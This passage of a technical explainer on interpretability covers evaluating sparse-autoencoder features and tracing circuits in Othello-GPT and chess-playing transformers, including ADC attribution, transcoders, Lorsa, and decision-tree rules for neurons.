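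The metrics can also compare models without an SAE, by treating each model's own neurons as the features. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) does this for chess models in which each MLP layer consists of eight smaller networks, or experts, with only two in use at a time. The paper's version favours the experts with the fewest active neurons, and it scored 0.428 for coverage and 0.840 for reconstruction, compared with 0.356 and 0.608 for an ordinary model with the same number of parameters in use.

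Much of that gain depends on starting the experts from the weights of an already trained ordinary model. When Yang and colleagues trained the same design from scratch, reconstruction was only 0.657, whereas training the ordinary model for longer gave 0.674. Several architectures that their designers had promoted as more interpretable scored below the ordinary model on these metrics.

### What the list of facts leaves out

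Karvonen and colleagues say that a main limit of their metrics is the choice of properties. Researchers choose which properties to test, and a feature with a clear meaning gets little credit if nobody thought to include it. One of their own SAE features fires when a rook threatens a queen, wherever the two pieces are. The closest property they test is whether the player to move can capture the opponent's queen. The rook feature would have low recall as a detector of that property, because a bishop or a knight can also attack the queen.

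The metrics also work only where code can compute the true state, and they do not test whether the features are useful for anything. Cao and colleagues tried one use, detecting illegal moves without labels. They took legal games, replaced one move with an illegal one, and measured how far the activations shifted from each move to the next. After an illegal move, the shifts tended to be smaller than usual for that stage of the game. This signal separated illegal from legal moves with an AUROC of 0.68 using the raw activations and about 0.75 using the features of a Gated SAE, the best of the eight designs. Some SAEs did not improve on the raw activations, and a linear probe trained on labelled moves reached 0.94.

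In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to change the play of Maia-2, a chess model that predicts the moves of human players at a chosen skill level. They studied positions where the model blunders at low skill settings but finds the best move at high ones. At the lowest settings, it chose the best move 14% of the time. Amplifying features linked to the relevant chess concepts raised that to 43%, while amplifying random features raised it only to 16%.

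## Tracing circuits through dictionary features

A feature for "d3 is mine" shows that the model represents whose disc is on d3, but not how it computes this. To explain the computation, researchers look for a circuit, a set of connected parts of the model that carry it out. They usually use activation patching: they replace one internal activation, for example with zero or with its average over other inputs, then rerun the model and measure how much a later activation or the output changes.

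He et al. set out to trace circuits between dictionary features in Othello-GPT without patching. A patched activation may be unlike any the model normally produces, so the model's response to it can be misleading. Other components can also make up for a missing one (the "hydra effect"), which makes the missing component look unimportant. Patching is also slow, because finding which of $n$ earlier features drive a later one takes $n$ runs of the model. They recommend their method as an efficient alternative but do not claim that it is better overall.

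### One dictionary per block

The residual stream starts as the embedding, the vector that stands for the move itself, and every block then adds its output. This is why He and colleagues train their dictionaries on the embedding and on each block's output. The input $\mathbf{x}$ to any later block is then approximately a sum of features from these dictionaries:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_{m}\sum_{k} f_k^{m}\,\mathbf{d}_k^{m}$$

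Here $m$ runs over the embedding and all earlier blocks, and $f$ and $\mathbf{d}$ are feature activations and directions, as before.

Dictionaries trained on the residual stream itself, like Huben's, do not fit together in this way. The dictionaries before and after a layer use different features, so subtracting one description from the other does not show what the layer added. He et al. also considered training dictionaries on the neurons inside each MLP, but these would need 4 to 16 times as many parameters, and some of their features might have no effect on the MLP's output.

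The 6-layer Othello-GPT that He and colleagues trained has only 1.2 million parameters, and 99.5% of its predictions are legal moves. They left out dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, because it encourages a model to store the same information several times. Each dictionary has 1,024 features.

The features differ by layer. In the first layer, many mark the square of the current move, and some also mark which neighbouring disc the move flips. In the second through fifth layers, many describe the board ("e2 is mine"). The last attention block has many features for empty squares, and the last MLP has features for legal moves, each of which directly raises the model's score for its move. To label a feature, He and colleagues looked at the 2,048 positions, out of 1.2 million, that activated it most. This shows what those positions have in common, but not how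 often the feature stays off when its label is true.

### Attributing a feature to earlier ones

An attention head computes a set of weights over the moves so far, then adds up information from those moves in proportion to the weights. The weights depend on the input in a complicated way, but once they are known, the rest is linear. He and colleagues take the weights from the actual run and treat them as constants. The contribution of feature $k$ at move $j$ to a later feature $Y$ at move $i$, through head $h$, is then

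$$A^{h}_{ij}\, f_k(j)\;\mathbf{w}_Y^{\top} W_O^{h} W_V^{h}\,\mathbf{d}_k .$$

$A^h_{ij}$ is the head's weight on move $j$, $W_V^h$ and $W_O^h$ are the matrices through which it passes information, and $\mathbf{w}_Y$ holds the encoder weights of feature $Y$. The sum of these contributions over all heads, moves and features, plus a constant, equals the activation of $Y$ before its ReLU, apart from the dictionaries' reconstruction error. Transformers rescale the vector before each block, and the method treats that scaling factor as a constant too.

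The weights themselves come from attention scores, one for each pair of moves. A score multiplies the residual streams at the two moves together, so it splits into a sum over pairs of features:

$$s_{ij} = \mathbf{x}_i^{\top} W_Q W_K^{\top}\mathbf{x}_j \approx \sum_{k}\sum_{l} f_k(i)\, f_l(j)\;\mathbf{d}_k^{\top} W_Q W_K^{\top}\mathbf{d}_l$$

He et al. tried this on a head in the second layer that reads mainly from the opponent's moves. For the attention score between moves 14 and 13, the strongest pairs combined a signal that Black played move 14 with a signal that White played move 13. Some signals were dictionary features, and others came from the vectors that encode the move number.

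MLPs are harder because their activation function is not linear. Many such functions have the form $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ acts as a gate. For ReLU, the gate is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Each neuron's $z$ depends on all the input features at once, so there is no exact way to divide the result among them. *Approximate Direct Contribution* (ADC) computes the gates from the full input and then holds them constant:

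$$\mathrm{ADC}(k) = \mathbf{w}_Y^{\top} W_{\text{out}}\big(W_{\text{in}} f_k\mathbf{d}_k \odot \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x})\big)$$

$W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are the MLP's two weight matrices, and $\odot$ multiplies neuron by neuron. With fixed gates, the contributions add up, but the calculation leaves out any effect a feature has by opening or shutting a gate.

This omission matters when a feature works by switching a neuron off. Consider a neuron that computes

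$$c = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b).$$

The output $c$ is 0 when $a$ and $b$ are both 0, and 1 when either or both are 1, so this is an OR gate. When $a=b=1$, the value inside the ReLU is −1, so the ReLU outputs 0. ADC then multiplies the contributions of both inputs by zero and attributes the whole output to the constant 1, although $c$ would be 0 without the two inputs.

Patching one input at a time also fails here, because $b$ keeps $c$ at 1 when $a$ is removed. The two methods differ when only one input is on. If $a$ is 1.1 and $b$ is 0, the gate is still shut and ADC gives $a$ no credit, but patching shows that $c$ falls to 0 when $a$ is removed.

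He et al. suspect that an OR gate computes one feature in the fifth layer, whose main contributors under ADC were constant offsets from two dictionaries. They report that such constants contributed little to most MLP features, and that the decomposition of those features made sense.

### Copying the board and detecting a flip

One circuit that He and colleagues traced copies the board state from earlier moves. In their example, White has just played move 8. They count the player who has just moved as "mine", so White's discs are mine at move 8 and Black's discs were mine at move 7. The most active feature in the third layer's attention output describes six squares near the new disc. Its three largest contributors come from three different moves:

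- At move 6, a feature marks a white disc as mine, and it is still mine at move 8.
- At move 7, a feature marks three black discs in a line as mine. They count as theirs at move 8.
- At move 8, a feature marks a disc that White has just flipped as mine.

One attention head carries the information from both of White's moves, and another carries it from Black's. The other heads contribute almost nothing. This division makes sense given the mine/theirs encoding, because the labels have to be swapped only for information from the opponent's moves.

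These three contributors explain only a small part of the feature's activation. He et al. say that most of the other contributors have the same or nearly the same meaning, so the three-input diagram simplifies a circuit with many near-copies.

A second circuit detects the flipped disc. A flip depends on at least three squares in a line, here a black disc between two white ones. The feature for the flipped disc comes from the second layer's MLP, and ADC traces it mainly to three features from the first attention block. Each represents one of the last three moves, which all lie on the line, and the attention heads also supply the colours. He and colleagues conclude that the MLP works as an AND gate, producing an output only when all three parts of the pattern are present. A list of the largest contributions does not prove this, because three inputs that simply add up would produce a similar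 list. Removing each input in turn would test the claim more directly.

### How well the method holds up

He and colleagues compared ADC with direct patching, which leaves one feature out of a block's input and recomputes only that block. They took the three most active features in each of the six MLPs for ten random games, a total of 180 features, and used both methods to list the five most important contributors to each. The average overlap, the number of contributors on both lists divided by the number on either list, was 0.68. Two lists of five that share four items score 0.67, so the methods typically disagreed about one contributor in five. They didn't run this test for attention because, with the weights fixed, the two methods should agree in theory.

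This makes ADC a reasonable substitute for direct patching, but both methods can be wrong in the same way, as with the OR gate. He and colleagues could not score their circuits against a known one, because none was available for this model. They describe the circuits as representative cases with clean structures, each traced on particular inputs, and claim no general understanding of the model.

The method also only partly explains attention, because it breaks down individual scores but does not explain their relative strength. A softmax function turns scores into weights by comparing each score with all the others, so a weight can fall because a different move's score rose.

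About 75% of the features in each dictionary never became active, which He and colleagues attributed to a sparsity penalty that was probably too weak. Even so, about 1,000 features were active in each residual stream, which has only 128 dimensions. A complete circuit with that many active features would be too large to read, which may be why the published circuits show only the top few contributors.

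### Rules that could serve as an answer key

Researchers need to know independently what the parts of a model compute to grade a circuit-tracing method. In 2024, Jennifer Lin and three colleagues began working this out for the standard 8-layer Othello-GPT by finding neurons that activate according to rules about the board. One neuron in the second layer is active when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then pushes the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

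The rule is only roughly right. The neuron does not check who owns the discs on B4 and C4, so it sometimes pushes the model toward the wrong answer, and later layers correct the error. Lin's group concluded that the model probably computes the board with many such local rules of thumb. This matters for the AND gate that He and colleagues describe, because one traced example cannot show whether a neuron checks who owns the middle disc or only whether the square is occupied. Both kinds of neuron would be active on a board where the opponent owns that disc.

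Singh and colleagues, including two members of Lin's group, automated the search. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree with at most four successive questions about the contents of every square, the latest move and the discs it flipped. The 913 neurons in layer 5 with compact rules are those whose activations the trees predicted with an $R^2$ above 0.7 (1 is perfect). Each tree converts into a readable rule, so a user can enter a board pattern and get a list of the neurons that should respond to it.

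They then tested whether the neurons matter. For every playable square, they chose two patterns that each make a move there legal, for example one along a diagonal and one along a row. They switched off the neurons for the first pattern and compared positions containing only that pattern with positions containing only the other.

| Effect on the move's probability | Target pattern | Control pattern |
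|---|---|---|
| Falls below 10% of its original value | 28.7% of cases | 9.4% |
| Falls below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| Falls below 1%, squares outside the central 4×4 | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The neurons clearly affect the pattern that their rules describe more than they affect the control. But in about 94% of the target cases, the move kept more than 1% of its original probability, so the rules miss much of what makes the model predict the move. Singh and colleagues offer their tool as a benchmark for other interpretability methods. It could be used to check whether a method finds the right neurons for a pattern, but it does not list all the connections between them.

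In 2025 Jim Maar described a mechanism that these rules do not capture. Most attention heads in the 8-layer model attend mainly to one player's moves, and Maar proposed that they copy each disc's colour from earlier moves, with more weight on recent moves and on moves that flipped the disc. This resembles the copying circuit that He and colleagues found in their smaller model. Excluding empty squares, a simplified version matched the colours that a probe read from the real attention output in 82% of cases.

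Maar also tested whether neurons with simple rules flip the discs. If so, the model should still flip the right discs when every neuron in a layer is switched off except those whose rule applies to the current move. It did no better than with all the neurons switched off, except in later layers, where many neurons stayed on. Maar considered only one family of rules and did not rule out a bug in the code.

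Maar's result is compatible with the decision trees. The neurons that Singh and colleagues describe best are in layers 5 and 6, where the model works out which moves are legal. The model computes flips mostly in earlier layers, where the trees fit less well. The trees are therefore least useful for checking the kind of computation that He and colleagues traced. This gap remained in November 2026, when Cao and colleagues still described research on Othello's rules inside the model as mainly about individual neurons and circuits for trapping and flipping discs.

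### From fixed gates to replacement layers

The same research group soon dropped ADC. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) replaced each MLP with a transcoder, a sparse network trained to predict the MLP's output from its input. An earlier feature $k$ then contributes $f_k\,\mathbf{w}_Y^{\top}\mathbf{d}_k$ to a transcoder feature $Y$. The factor $\mathbf{w}_Y^{\top}\mathbf{d}_k$ is the same on every input, whereas in ADC the strength of a connection changes whenever a gate opens or shuts. However, the transcoder only approximates the MLP. Ge and colleagues treat its errors as uninterpretable parts of the circuit and remove them before tracing.

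They applied the method to GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI in which researchers had already found some circuits by patching. One of these circuits completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". With the new method, they found largely the same attention heads, and also found that swapping the first two names changes which features the model uses but not which heads. The Othello study had no circuit found by other means against which to check its results.

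Whether transcoders find truer features than SAEs is still unsettled. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP can be active at once, so the vectors that make up each MLP's output are known. The closest transcoder vectors matched these known vectors with an average score of 0.709, and the closest SAE vectors with 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that published comparisons disagree about which of the two better reconstructs a layer's output, and that transcoders did worse in all six layers compared in one large set of trained dictionaries.

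Transcoders don't address attention. Like the Othello study, circuit tracing in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) still fixes the attention weights, so it leaves out any effect that features have on them. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced Lorsa, a sparse replacement for attention that splits the original heads into many small ones. Each small head passes along a single number, and only a few are active at a time.

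*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin et al., 2026) combined the two to study the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that plays at grandmaster level even without searching ahead. The network has 15 layers and, unlike Othello-GPT, takes the board itself as input, with one position per square. Lin and colleagues replaced every MLP with a transcoder and every attention block with a Lorsa, each with 16,384 features.

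Because the rules of chess are known, they could write a test for what a feature seems to mean and check it by program:

| What the feature marks | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opposing knight | 100% | 100% |
| A square that the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| A square where an opposing rook or queen may soon give check | 98.3% | 39.5% |
| A square where the opposing queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
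| The starting square of the model's preferred move | 88.0% | 1.7% |

Precision is often high but recall is often low, which Lin and colleagues attribute mainly to descriptions that are broader than the features. For example, a feature described as detecting mating threats may respond to only one kind. The examples are hand-picked, so the table does not show how many features have a clear meaning.

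To connect the features into pathways, Lin and colleagues went back to intervention. They subtracted a feature's contribution from the residual stream, reran the model, and recorded how the chosen move's probability and the later features changed. This also measures effects on attention, but it brings back the problems the Othello method was meant to avoid. In one position, White's queen, protected by a bishop on d3, can give checkmate by taking the pawn on h7. Three Lorsa features carry information from the bishop's square to h7, but cutting that link in all three lowered the probability of the mating move only from 28.8% to 23.4%. Lin and colleagues explain that features in several layers do similar work, so the remaining ones make up for much of the loss.

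The replacement layers are also imperfect copies, each explaining more than 60% of the variance in the output of the block it replaces. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes this layer-by-layer accuracy from how well a model made of replacements behaves as a whole, and accurate layers do not guarantee that the whole model behaves well.

Chess allows a check that is rarely possible with ordinary text, because a researcher can change one fact on the board and leave the rest alone. In the same position, the network slightly preferred a different move to the checkmate, and the pathways suggested that White's pawn on g2 was the reason. Removing the feature that detects this pawn raised the probability of the mating move to 90.6%, and taking the pawn off the board raised it to 91.7%. The match shows that the feature stands for the pawn. But the feature is in the first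 layer, where deleting it is almost the same as deleting the pawn from the input, so the test is much weaker evidence about the later steps of the pathway.
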